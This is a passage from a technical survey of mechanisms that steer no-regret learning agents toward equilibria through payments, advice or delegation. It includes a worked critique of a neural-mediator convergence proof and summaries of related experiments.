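Each defection therefore adds 1 to a player's regret for not having cooperated throughout. Suppose that after *T* rounds each player's regret is at most √*T*, a rate that standard no-regret algorithms achieve up to a constant. In 10,000 rounds, each player then defects at most 100 times. The mediator pays 2 only when exactly one player defects. This happens in at most 200 rounds, so the mediator pays at most 400 in total, or 0.04 a round. Both players cooperate in at least 9,800 rounds.

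Over a million rounds, the same calculation allows 1,000 defections per player and a total payment of 4,000. The average falls to 0.004, but the total grows. Zhang and colleagues prove in their steering paper that no fixed total budget is enough in general. Their proof uses a game with a bad equilibrium and a better one. The players stay at the bad equilibrium unless the current payments give someone a reason to leave, in which case they switch for that round to actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2. A budget of *B* can cover fewer than 2*B* such rounds, after which the players stay at the bad equilibrium for good. Their regret stays within the permitted √*T* rate because that allowance keeps growing while the budget is fixed.

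### The steering theorems

Stag Hunt is an easy case because each player strictly prefers to cooperate when the other does. At some equilibria, a player is indifferent between the target action and another one, and a promise that costs nothing at the target does not break that tie. No-regret learners may then keep choosing the other action. The mediator of Zhang and colleagues therefore pays a small bonus, α, on top of its compensation.

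With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the compensation set at 1, the target action beats every alternative by at least the bonus α, whatever the others do. A player with total regret *R* can therefore deviate at most *R*/α times. A larger bonus allows fewer deviations, but the mediator pays it in every round. With *n* players, setting α = √ε balances these effects, where ε = 4*nR*(*T*)/*T* and *R*(*T*) is a known bound on each player's regret. In this bound, regret is divided by the range of payoffs, including payments. The average payment to each player and the *directness gap* are then both at most 2√ε. The directness gap adds up the differences between how often each outcome occurred and how often it would have occurred at the target.

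If *R*(*T*) = √*T*, both bounds shrink like *T*^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. For two players and 10,000 rounds, the bound on each player's average payment is 0.57, more than half the range of the original payoffs. After 100 million rounds, it is 0.057. The Stag Hunt calculation gives far smaller numbers because it uses the payoffs of one favourable game, while the theorem must hold for every pure Nash equilibrium of every one-shot game. Both results concern averages, so they allow occasional bursts of defection however long play continues.

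#### When the mediator sees only the moves

In a sequential game, a player's strategy also covers situations that never arise. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same *T*^(−1/4) rate when the mediator can see whole strategies, with no single payment above 3. If the mediator sees only the moves the players make, no fixed cap on payments works in every game.

They show this with a version of Stag Hunt for *n* players. The game has *n* + 1 equally likely cases. In *n* of them, a different player is singled out, and in the last, all the players go on a joint hunt. A player singled out earns 1/2 by choosing Hare and nothing by choosing Stag. In a joint hunt, the players move in turn from a random starting point, and each earns 1 if all choose Stag. If any player chooses Hare, the hunt ends and nobody earns anything. A player can't tell which case it is in. The best equilibrium is for everyone to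 choose Stag, but everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium.

Suppose the players are all choosing Hare. To tempt one to switch without paying it forever, the mediator has to tie the payment to a situation that no longer arises once everyone chooses Stag. The only such situation is a joint hunt that this player opens with Stag and the next player ends with Hare, which occurs once in *n*(*n* + 1) rounds. The player gives up 1/2 whenever it is singled out, which happens once in *n* + 1 rounds, so the payment has to exceed *n*/2. With 100 players, the mediator would have to offer more than 50 in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

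Steering is still possible if the cap on payments can grow with the number of rounds, *T*. The mediator pays a small bonus when everyone has followed the target, and a large amount to those who followed it when someone else did not. If the agents' regret grows like √*T*, the large payment grows like *T*^(1/8) and the directness gap shrinks like *T*^(−1/4). The bound on the average payment shrinks like *T*^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

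In practice, much smaller payments were often enough. Zhang and colleagues considered the theorem's settings too extreme for their experiments, so they fixed the large payment and adjusted the bonus according to how closely the players were following the target. In most of the games tested, a payment of 8 or less brought the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The experiments tested only CFR+, a standard regret-minimising algorithm for sequential games, while the theorem covers every algorithm with low enough regret.

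#### Why some targets also need advice

The targets so far have been pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 shows that payments alone can't always steer players to a mixed equilibrium if total payments grow more slowly than *T*.

In their example, two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they choose different ones. The mediator wants the equilibrium with the lowest welfare, in which both toss coins. (The result doesn't depend on this perverse aim. If a third player with no choices loses 10 whenever the first two match, the coin-tossing equilibrium has the highest welfare, −5 against −8. But the steering theorems are equally indifferent to whether the mediator's target is good for the players.)

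Suppose the players choose a pure equilibrium of the current modified game whenever one exists. They then have no regret, and without payments they always match. The mediator has to pay each player at least 2 in every round to make a mismatch an equilibrium. It could try to remove all the pure equilibria so that the players have to randomise, but then its offers must be so large that the players either collect substantial payments or keep their welfare high.

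Advice solves this problem because the mediator does the randomizing and privately tells each player what to do. Following the advice is then a pure strategy, so the mediator can reward it like any other pure target. The same method reaches every correlated equilibrium at the same rates. In Chicken, for example, payments can lead no-regret learners to follow the best advice, which gives a welfare of 5⅓, while the average payment goes to zero. Bonuses can also make up for small errors in the advice. In the earlier example of overshoot in Chicken, any bonus above about 0.015 for obeying removes the incentive to defect.

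If the mediator can see the players' full strategies, it doesn't have to know the best equilibrium beforehand. It can search for it while steering, using the penalised objective from its contest with a deviator. The bounds on payments, deviations and the shortfall from the best equilibrium then all shrink like *T*^(−1/6) over *T* rounds, so halving them takes 64 times as many rounds. They are also proportional to the critical multiplier in that objective.

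### When the mediator doesn't know what the players want

All these payments depend on knowing the players' payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, drop that assumption for one-shot games that the players repeat. The mediator knows only who the players are, their available actions and the range of their payoffs. In each round it sets payments, sends each player a signal and watches what they do.

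The mediator can learn only the differences in payoff between a player's own actions. If the row player received an extra 10 whenever the column player cooperated, the row player's choices wouldn't change, so no one could detect the bonus from its behaviour. Incentives also depend only on these differences, so the mediator can set them without knowing about such bonuses.

A mediator can't measure the difference in value between two actions to a learner by raising the payment for the less attractive one until the learner switches, because the learner's past affects its behaviour. A learner that has done much better than any fixed action would have done has negative regret, so it can play badly for a long time and still count as a no-regret learner. The mediator can learn nothing about the difference from its choices during that time.

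The solution is to play a zero-sum game against the player, with the mediator trying to minimise the player's total reward:

1. The mediator starts by offering a payment of 1 for every action.
2. After each round it lowers the payments for the actions the player has just used and raises the others, so that the payments always have the same sum.
3. At the end it averages the payments over all rounds. The less it paid for an action on average, the more the player values that action.

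Suppose a player has two actions worth 0.7 and 0.3 to it. The mediator's average payments for them approach 0.8 and 1.2, which make both actions worth 1.5 in total. The mediator never observes the player's values, but it can infer the difference between them from the 0.4 gap between its own payments. The payments converge this way because the average play of two no-regret learners in a zero-sum game approaches equilibrium, and in this game the equilibrium payments cancel the player's preference between the actions.

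With several players, the mediator studies one at a time. It tells the others which actions to take and pays them 2 for obeying, which is more than they could gain by disobeying because the game's payoffs are between 0 and 1. It then repeats the procedure for every combination of the others' actions. A special signal marks the player under study, and the method assumes that each player has low regret separately for every signal it can receive. Otherwise, a player could build up large negative regret while the mediator was studying someone else.

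To learn every difference to within ε, the mediator needs a number of rounds that grows like 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of cells in the payoff table. No method can do fundamentally better. In a two-player game with two actions each, the players' actions convey at most two bits per round, and players whose regret still averages more than about 2ε a round can hide differences of size ε.

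#### Payments that never end

Once the mediator has learned the game, it can steer the players. Zhang and colleagues also let it keep paying forever if the outcome is worth the money. It maximizes its own utility minus what it pays. They define a *correlated equilibrium with payments* as a combination of advice and payments under which no player gains by disobeying. They prove that even a mediator that knows the game can't guarantee a higher average value than the best such equilibrium against every kind of no-regret learner, except by an amount that vanishes as *T* grows. A mediator that starts without knowing the game can come within a multiple of *T*^(−1/4) of that value.

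The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the limit. Suppose the mediator wants to maximize social welfare minus its payments. Mutual cooperation raises welfare from 2 to 6 and costs 2 a round, which leaves 4. Asking only one player to cooperate raises it to 4 and costs 1, which leaves 3. The mediator therefore does best to pay for mutual cooperation in every round, and 4 is the most it can count on.

The limit is a worst case over learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on games without payments, where a principal gained more than the usual equilibrium value when players used certain common algorithms. A mediator that knows how its players learn may be able to do the same, at their expense.

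### Learning from final outcomes

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to sequential games in which the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only how each round plays out. The steering paper assumed known payoffs and left open the problem of finding the best equilibrium while steering with this little information.

They return to the idea of raising a payment until the player switches. To keep the player's history from affecting a test, they give each test a new label, or *context*. Each player must keep a separate learning state for each context, so it starts fresh in each new one.

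For a one-shot game, the mediator keeps a range that must contain the switching point, the payment at which a chosen action becomes the player's best. It tests two payments, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range. If the player takes the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment was probably high enough, and if it does so in at most a quarter, the payment was too low. A share in between is inconclusive. The mediator tests two payments because one may fall right at the switching point.

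This happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs divided by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 0.25 less by cooperating than by defecting. The starting range is 0 to 1, so the test payments are 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.25 the player is indifferent, and its behaviour may be inconclusive. At 0.75 it clearly prefers to cooperate, so the mediator can lower the top of the range to 0.8 or less, including a margin for error. The mediator repeats the test until the range is narrow enough.

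The number of rounds still grows like 1/ε², but much more slowly with the size of the game. In Yorulmaz and Başar's comparison, for a game with two players and two actions each, the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from 32,768 to 32, ignoring constants. Sequential games add another difficulty because the mediator can't learn what players want in a situation that rarely arises. If a decision comes up once in 1,000 rounds, the mediator needs on the order of 1,000 rounds to see it even once.

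The full algorithm uses about *T*^(3/4) of the *T* rounds for tests and the rest for steering, improving its advice as its estimates improve. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink like *T*^(−1/4), and average payments shrink like *T*^(−1/8). As in the steering paper, the largest possible payment has to grow, here like *T*^(1/8).

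Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on a Stag Hunt with 20 random seeds and on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, with 10. In Stag Hunt, the players began following the advice after the first few updates, while it was still close to random. Their play became good well after that, as the advice improved. In poker, the payments and both gaps fell after an unsettled start. The players again used CFR+. Stag Hunt is an easy test because its best outcome is already a strict equilibrium.

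The assumption about contexts is the hardest to carry over to other learners. A neural network that receives the context as an input uses the same weights for all contexts, so what it learned in one test could affect its behaviour in the next. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as future work.

They also contrast their approach with research that models how the players learn. Such research often assumes that the mediator changes its payments so slowly that the players settle down between changes, so it can treat their current behaviour as the equilibrium for its current payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a slow mediator might move each player's bonus for cooperating towards 3, the benefit that cooperation brings to the partner. Cooperation would take over once the bonus passed 1. The mediator would pay 6 a round when about 2 would be enough, but it would never need to find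 the exact switching point. But no-regret learners needn't settle down at all, so this approach assumes more about how the players learn.

### What delegation adds

Paying for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma costs 2 in every round. The delegation contract described earlier achieves cooperation without payments. A player who leaves the contract gets at most 1 instead of 3, so mutual delegation is a *mediated equilibrium*, an equilibrium of the game that includes the option to delegate.

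The threat behind the contract limits a player who leaves to at most 1, so the mediator can choose any outcome that gives both players more than 1, including unfair ones. Suppose that when both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both half the time, and otherwise defects for the row player and cooperates for the column player. The row player then averages 3.5 and the column player 1.5, so neither gains by leaving.

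Learners may never delegate. Two players who always defect have no regret, because neither would get a higher payoff by being the only one to delegate. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium.

Promising a small payment solves this. Suppose, for example, that the mediator pays 1 to anyone who delegates while the other player doesn't. Delegating now beats every alternative by at least 1, whatever the other player does. If each player's regret is at most √*T*, each fails to delegate at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The mediator therefore pays at most 200 in total, compared with about 20,000 for buying cooperation directly.

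#### Symmetric games

The argument extends to every symmetric game, meaning one in which all players have the same actions and their payoffs don't depend on their identities. If everyone delegates, the mediator picks the joint action with the highest welfare *W* and randomly assigns its actions to the players, so each of the *n* players expects *W*/*n*. If a player doesn't delegate, the mediator needs a response that keeps that player's expected payoff at or below *W*/*n*.

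John Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same, possibly randomised, strategy. If one player leaves, the mediator plays that strategy for everyone who stays, so the leaver can get at most the equilibrium payoff *v*. All *n* players would get *v* at that equilibrium, and their total can't exceed *W*, so *v* is at most *W*/*n*. No player therefore gains by being the only one to leave, and the mediator achieves the highest possible welfare without paying anyone.

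In Chicken, this means mutual cooperation and a welfare of 6, compared with 5⅓ from the best advice. If one player leaves, the mediator tosses a coin to choose the other player's move, so the leaver gets at most 2 instead of the 3 they would get by staying.

The proof doesn't cover players who stop delegating together. Suppose three players each choose A or B. If all three agree, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the two who agree get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. Each player expects 1/3 by delegating. But two players can stop delegating and both choose whichever action the mediator is less likely to pick for the third. The third player's action then differs from theirs at least half the time, so whatever the mediator's strategy, each of the two gets at least 5/12 on average, which is more than 1/3.

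These results also assume that the players know the contract and trust the mediator to keep it. With a trained mediator, the players have to learn from experience how it treats those who delegate.

The table compares the results. "Low regret" means that total regret grows no faster than √*T*, and the rates leave out factors that depend on the game.

| Result | What the mediator can do and see | Assumption about players | Guarantee |
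|---|---|---|---|
| Monderer and Tennenholtz: one target outcome | Promises payments; knows payoffs; sees actions | Never use dominated strategies | Cost equals the sum of the gains from deviating alone, which is zero at an equilibrium |
| Zhang and colleagues: steering in one-shot games | Pays; knows payoffs; sees actions; needs advice for mixed or correlated targets | Low regret, with a known bound | Average payments and directness gap shrink like *T*^(−1/4) |
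| Zhang and colleagues: steering in sequential games | As above, but sees only the moves made; largest payment grows with *T* | Low regret, with a known bound | Payments shrink like *T*^(−1/8), directness gap like *T*^(−1/4) |
| Zhang and colleagues: finding the target while steering | Pays and advises; knows payoffs; sees full strategies | Low regret | Payments, directness gap and shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink like *T*^(−1/6) |
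| Zhang and colleagues: one-shot games with unknown payoffs | Pays and advises; sees actions | Low regret for every signal | Value after payments comes within about *T*^(−1/4) of the best possible; payments may continue forever |
| Yorulmaz and Başar: sequential games with unknown payoffs | Pays and advises; sets contexts; sees only how each round plays out; largest payment grows with *T* | Low regret in every context, with separate learning states | With high probability, directness gap and shortfall shrink like *T*^(−1/4) and payments like *T*^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms |
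| Delegation in symmetric games | Acts for those who delegate; knows payoffs; makes no payments | Know and trust the contract; leave only one at a time | Highest possible welfare is an equilibrium, but learners may not reach it |

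## Codes fed to two adversarial learners: a claimed proof and its experiments

Most of the guarantees so far concern mediators whose rule comes from an algorithm with a known error bound. *Follow the Neurally-Perturbed Leader for Adversarial Training* (Azarafrooz, 2020) claims a guarantee for a mediator that is a neural network and learns alongside the players. The players are also neural networks, playing a zero-sum game, and the mediator appends a code to both of their inputs. It cannot raise the players' total welfare, which is always zero, so its purpose is to make them settle at the equilibrium instead of circling it. The proof has a serious error, so any support for the design has to come from its experiments.

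### Why adversarial learners circle

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Suppose the player who wants to match shows heads 90% of the time and the other shows heads 50% of the time. The other player can now win by showing tails more often. Once it does, the matching player also does better with tails and moves the same way, which gives the other player a reason to turn back towards heads. If both use multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, and adjust continuously, they pass through these four points and return to the first:

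| Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |

Under this rule, the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Let *p* and *q* be the two players' chances of showing heads. The product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) then stays constant. It is 0.0225 on this orbit and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach the equilibrium.

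Over a full lap, each player shows heads half the time, so their average play matches the equilibrium, as it should for no-regret learners in a zero-sum game. Azarafrooz repeats a comparison from earlier work, that calling this convergence is like saying the moon converges to the earth because it orbits it. The difference between average and final play matters in practice because engineers normally keep the last version of a network they train. Playing the average would mean storing many old versions and picking one at random.

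Learning in discrete steps is worse, because it drives the players away from fair coins. Let *x* = 2*p* − 1 and *y* = 2*q* − 1 measure how far each player is from a fair coin, so that the matching player's expected payoff is *xy*. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, *x* rises by η*y* and *y* falls by η*x*. The squared distance from the centre, *x*² + *y*², therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until *p* or *q* reaches 0 or 1.

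Training can fail to converge even when a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) studies a zero-sum game between a classifier and an attacker who perturbs its inputs. The game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which the classifier puts no weight on the features that make it vulnerable, but standard adversarial training, in which the two sides take turns playing a best response, does not converge. The paper proposes a different training procedure that aims for the equilibrium without a third agent.

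### How the mediator works

Azarafrooz starts from *follow the leader*, a learning rule in which a player chooses whatever would have done best against all past play. An existing variant, follow the perturbed leader, adds random noise. In the new version the disturbance comes from a trained mediator. Each round goes as follows:

1. The mediator receives some information about the game, such as the players' latest strategies, and produces a code.
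2. Both players receive the code, which changes the loss that results from any given pair of strategies.
3. Each player adds up losses over a short queue of its recent strategies and takes a gradient step on the sum.
4. The mediator estimates how much the players could gain by switching between the strategies in their queues, and takes a policy-gradient step to reduce those gains.
5. The players' new strategies join the queues.

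(As printed, the pseudocode adds the current loss once for each stored strategy and never evaluates the stored strategies themselves. This is presumably a slip, since the mediator needs the differences between them.)

The mediator's reward is

*r* = −Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* max(0, *g*₁(*i*, *j*, *c*) + *g*₂(*i*, *j*, *c*)),

where *g*₁(*i*, *j*, *c*) is what the first player would gain, with code *c* in place, by switching from its *i*th past strategy to its *j*th, and *g*₂ is the same for the second player. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the second player has shown heads 60% of the time. The matching player would then gain 0.16 by switching from 50% heads to 90%. If the second player had shown heads half the time, no switch would gain anything.

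Azarafrooz uses three versions of this penalty, which can give different values. Suppose one player would gain 0.3 by switching and the other would lose 0.5 by switching. The formula above adds the two numbers before discarding negative totals, so the penalty is zero. The last line of the proof discards negatives for each player separately, so the penalty is 0.3. The implementation squares the gains instead. If it squares each player's gain separately, the penalty is 0.34, and most of it comes from the player who would lose by switching.

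### The argument for convergence

The proof uses entropy, which measures how random a strategy is. A strategy with probabilities *pₐ* has entropy −Σ *pₐ* ln *pₐ*, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The *cross-entropy* from the equilibrium to the players' current strategies is −Σ *pₐ*\* ln *pₐ*, where *pₐ*\* are the equilibrium probabilities and the sum covers both players' actions. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

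cross-entropy = entropy of the equilibrium + distance to the equilibrium.

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the players are exactly at the equilibrium.

Theorem 1 states that cross-entropy stays constant when players use continuous-time multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. This is correct because each player is indifferent between all its actions at such an equilibrium, so the changes in the two players' terms cancel. In matching pennies, the constant cross-entropy is another form of the constant product from before.

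In Lemma 2, Azarafrooz concludes that if the sum is constant, raising the entropy of the equilibrium must lower the distance. In Azarafrooz's picture, the players are on nested orbits, and the mediator moves them inwards one orbit at a time until the distance is zero.

The original game fixes the equilibrium, so the mediator can raise that entropy only by changing the game, which the codes are supposed to do. For Theorem 3, Azarafrooz starts with the problem of finding the equilibrium with the highest entropy and takes its dual, a second optimisation problem in which a multiplier weights each possible switch between strategies. The code then replaces the multipliers, and the mediator's penalty becomes an upper bound on the quantity to minimise. From this and Lemma 2, Azarafrooz concludes that every zero-sum game converges to a mixed Nash equilibrium without cycling if the mediator follows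 its reward.

### Where the proof breaks

Searches for the paper's title found no published critique, so the check below is original. Readers can repeat it with a calculator.

Matching pennies contradicts the lemma. Each player's equilibrium strategy has an entropy of ln 2, for a total of 1.386 nats, which is the maximum for two players with two actions each. The players in the earlier example, with strategies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), have a cross-entropy of 1.897, and their distance from equilibrium is the difference, 0.511. If cross-entropy stays constant, the distance cannot fall below 0.511, because the mediator cannot raise the entropy any further. The same problem arises from every starting point except the equilibrium.

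A defender could answer that a code changes the conserved quantity as well as the equilibrium. It does, but the lemma needs the cross-entropy to hold still while the equilibrium moves. A version of matching pennies with uneven stakes shows what can happen otherwise. The players compete for 1 when the matching player shows heads and for 4 when it shows tails:

| Uneven pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
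| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −4, 4 | 4, −4 |

At the equilibrium, the matching player (the row player) shows heads 80% of the time and the other player tosses a fair coin. Suppose the players are already at this equilibrium when the mediator sends a code that evens out the stakes. At the new equilibrium, both players toss fair coins, so the equilibrium's entropy rises from 1.194 to 1.386, as recommended in the lemma. But the distance also rises, from 0 to 0.223, because the cross-entropy rises more, from 1.194 to 1.609.

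If the players settle on fair coins while the code is in place, they have solved the modified game exactly, but in the original game the column player could win 1.5 per round by always showing heads. Azarafrooz never shows that the limit of the modified game solves the original one, and the mediator's reward includes only gains measured with the code in place.

The reward can also fail to penalize the cycling it is meant to prevent. The proof uses the average of past strategies in place of the equilibrium. Over full laps of the orbit in matching pennies, each player's average strategy is a fair coin flip, so the other player gains nothing against it by switching from one past strategy to another. The penalty, summed over the whole history, would then be close to zero while the players kept circling. The short queue may avoid this in practice, since five recent strategies don't have to cover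 a full lap.

Several smaller gaps remain. Azarafrooz treats the code as if it could replace the multipliers but doesn't derive this, and lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. The mediator's own training isn't guaranteed to succeed. Theorem 1 also assumes an equilibrium that uses every action, although Theorem 3 covers "any zero-sum game", and it assumes continuous time, although the algorithm takes discrete gradient steps.

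Azarafrooz (2022) later presented a workshop paper with the same title. Its abstract drops the sentence about guaranteed convergence and describes the method more cautiously as "addressing" cyclic dynamics, though it still mentions theoretical results. The method may work despite the broken proof, since two gradient learners and a trained third network could converge for reasons unrelated to the lemma.

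### What happened in the experiments

Azarafrooz ran the method on two small games, an image generator and several imitation tasks. The queue held five strategies, and each code was two numbers, except in one run that used a single number. The results are plots and images, without tables of scores.

In matching pennies, the learners without a mediator circled the equilibrium, whether they used a standard regularised version of follow the leader, at both small and large learning rates, or the version with random noise. With the mediator, they reached the equilibrium. This is the most direct evidence for the idea, and the noisy baseline makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. But the experiment represents strategies as unrestricted numbers, with the equilibrium at zero, instead of as probabilities. The entropies in the proof aren't defined for such numbers,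 so the experiment can't confirm the theorem.

The second small game changes one player's loss so that it can't go below zero. The regularised learner didn't converge, the noisy one circled, and the mediated one reached the equilibrium with codes of either length. Azarafrooz presents this as evidence that the method doesn't need convex losses. As written, though, the game is no longer zero-sum, since one player's loss is zero whenever the other's is positive. Play also converged only when the mediator sent random samples from its output distribution. In ordinary matching pennies it sent the mean, and the theorem doesn't explain the difference.

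A generative adversarial network is a larger zero-sum game. One network makes images out of random noise, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Azarafrooz added the mediator to DCGAN, a standard design, and trained both versions on celebrity photographs for 25 epochs. Training was smoother with the mediator, and the inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, varied less. This smaller variation doesn't establish that the images were better.

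#### Imitating an expert

The remaining tests use generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. An agent acts in an environment while a discriminator tries to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's recorded behaviour, and the agent learns to fool the discriminator. The mediator sends both a new code at every step.

The most demanding environment was CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels and rewards only the collection of a coin. Azarafrooz trained an expert on 500 levels until its reward reached 6.3, recorded its play, and trained imitators on either one level or an unlimited supply. The mediated version learned only a little more efficiently than plain GAIL on a single level, but its advantage was clearer with unlimited levels, where an agent almost never sees the same level twice. The CoinRun learning curves are averages over three random seeds. The mediated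 version also did better, with less variation, on the simple control tasks of balancing a pendulum and driving a car up a hill.

In the last test, three experts drew different circle-like paths, and the imitator had to reproduce all three kinds from a mixed set of demonstrations. After 200,000 steps, the mediated agent's paths separated the three kinds more clearly than those of plain GAIL or GAIL with random perturbations. The evidence is a set of pictures from the last 40,000 steps.

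These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the mediator's effect on cycling. Each code in the imitation tasks depends on the agent's previous action, so it gives the agent a short memory that plain GAIL lacks. The mediated version also drops GAIL's usual entropy bonus and uses a loss from another kind of adversarial network. If the baselines kept the original objective, some of the gain may come from these changes. The circle test comes from the paper on InfoGAIL, an earlier method that gives the agent one fixed code for each trajectory, yet InfoGAIL isn't among the baselines. A comparison would have shown whether a trained mediator separates the experts better than a simpler code does.

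An agent trained this way takes the code as part of its input, so the mediator has to keep running after training unless someone shows that the agent works without the code.

### Learners that ignore their codes

Azarafrooz recognises that players may ignore the codes and relies on the mediator's reward to prevent this. But the players never receive that reward. They train on their own losses, and a network can learn to set the weights on an unhelpful input to zero.

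*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation at the University of Warwick, shows how easily this can happen. Two networks read the payoffs of a two-action coordination game, and each got a private recommendation from a mediator with a fixed rule. The games changed constantly, so the networks had to learn a general policy. Each first learned to minimise its squared *personal regret*, the gain from switching to its best action against the other's current strategy.

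None of these learners used the recommendations. In the final measurements, both players cooperated with probability 1.0000 whatever the mediator recommended. Sampat enlarged the encoding of the signal to as many as 64 numbers, multiplied it into the network's representation of the game so that the network couldn't process one without the other, and estimated regret from sampled actions instead of exact probabilities. The success rate stayed at 0%. A curriculum that began with games in which obeying gave both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium raised it to 43%, but most of the obedience disappeared once training returned to the full range of games.

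Personal regret is zero at every Nash equilibrium, including those in which both learners ignore the mediator. Once the learners reach one of these, they have no incentive under their objective to use the mediator's signal.

Sampat then replaced personal regret with *obedience regret*, which turns the obedience inequalities into a loss. For each recommendation, it measures how much the player could gain by choosing a different action, given what the opponent's network would do. To pass the test, a player's strategy had to change with the signal, and its most likely action had to match the recommendation each time. Networks trained with this loss passed in 79% of unseen games on average, with a range of 68% to 90% across 100 checkpoints, each tested on 100 games.

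The test is lenient, because a player can pass it while following each recommendation only slightly more than half the time. In one example, a network followed one recommendation with a probability of about 0.8 and the other with about 0.6. The formula for the loss helps explain the weak compliance. As printed, it compares the recommended action with the alternatives but leaves out the player's own policy, so a player can have zero loss without following the recommendation. The loss also has no gradient with respect to that player's weights. Any learning must come through the opponent's loss, or from something in the code that the formula omits. The loss had fallen to zero by the first checkpoint, 9,000 steps into a run of 900,000.

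The failure under personal regret is easier to interpret than the later success. It suggests that making a signal more prominent does not help if the players have no reason to use it. Azarafrooz does not report testing how much the players relied on their codes, for example by replacing the codes with noise after training.

### Outer loops that control the learning itself

Other researchers have trained a network to steer two learners without sending them anything to interpret. The network controls part of the learning process, so the learners can't ignore it, but an outside mediator usually doesn't have that much power over them.

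Feng, Slumbers and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Auto-Curricula*, train a network to choose opponents. An agent that always trains against the latest version of its opponent can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. A common remedy is to keep a population of old agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. In Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a leading method of this kind, the mixture is a Nash equilibrium computed from the table of results between existing agents. In *Neural Auto-Curricula*, the network takes that table as input and chooses the mixture instead.

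Feng and colleagues train the network to make the final population hard to exploit, meaning that even the best possible opponent could win little against it. They do this with a meta-gradient, which is the gradient of that objective taken through each new agent's learning updates back to the network's choices. Where they can't compute one, they try small random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that work better.

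Across five kinds of zero-sum game, the learned method generally matched or beat PSRO, but did slightly worse in iterated matching pennies. It did best where new agents could only approximate a best response. In one game, Feng and colleagues cut the gradient so that the network's updates no longer reflected how its choices affected later agents' training, and the final population became easier to exploit. A network trained on Kuhn poker also beat PSRO on Leduc poker, a larger game. The method has no convergence theorem, but exploitability, unlike Azarafrooz's reward, measures distance from equilibrium in the original game.

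#### Removing correlation

In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, Sychrovský, Solinas and colleagues (2026) train a network to remove the correlation that a mediator would normally add, which no-regret learners can also produce without one. The paper's simplest example is the Shapley game, in which each player has three actions. The first player wins 1 by choosing the same action as the second, and the second wins 1 by choosing the next action in a fixed cycle. Learners can cycle endlessly through the six outcomes in which one player wins.

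The players average 1/2 each on this cycle and 1/3 each at the Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random. Removing the correlation therefore lowers their average payoff by a third. A mediator designed to promote welfare would keep the correlation, but Sychrovský and colleagues want strategies that each player can follow independently.

Their network predicts the regret that each player will see next, and the player chooses its strategy as if the prediction had already come true. During training, the network minimises the mutual information between the players' actions, meaning how much one player's action reveals about the other's. If the remaining mutual information is at most ε after *T* rounds, the most that any player can gain by deviating from the average strategies is at most

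*O*(1/√*T*) + 2*M*√(2ε),

where *M* is the largest payoff in absolute value. In the Shapley game, the six-outcome cycle has a mutual information of ln 1.5, or 0.405, and the bound is useless. At 0.0001, the second term falls to 0.028.

Keeping the predictions within fixed bounds ensures that the players have low regret whatever the network outputs. Even if bad training leaves the players correlated, they therefore still approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Azarafrooz's mediator has no such safeguard, because its claimed guarantee depends on what the network learns.

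The table gives the share of games in which each method reduced the possible gain from deviating to 0.00001 or less. The Shapley games have one altered payoff, and the two-player Leduc games have altered tie payoffs that make the games no longer zero-sum. The "plus" version is a standard modification that resets negative accumulated regrets to zero.

| Method | Shapley games | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
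| Best standard algorithm | 25% | 16% |
| Learned predictions | 14% | 73% |
| Learned predictions, "plus" version | 100% | 96% |

With a looser threshold of 0.001, two of the standard algorithms also solved every Shapley game. The network was trained on runs of only 32 steps, yet it kept improving the players' strategies for more than 10,000 steps. However, a network trained on Shapley games with the altered payoff between 0 and 1/2 did not lead the learners to a Nash equilibrium when that payoff was between −1 and 0. Sychrovský and colleagues suggest that the same method could search for equilibria with high welfare by training the network to maximise the players' total payoff, but they leave this for future work.

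## Simulations of a planner that looks one learning step ahead

A planner network can steer learners towards higher welfare by rewarding and fining them. Baumann and colleagues published an early version of this idea in 2018. After each round, their planner sees the players' actions and adds a reward to each player's payoff or subtracts a fine from it. The method has no convergence theorem, so the evidence for it comes from simulations, mostly of two-player games with two actions.

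### The look-ahead gradient

The planner's payments affect social welfare *V* only by changing what the players learn, so the gradient of *V* with respect to the planner's parameters θ*ₚ* is zero when the players' policies are held fixed.

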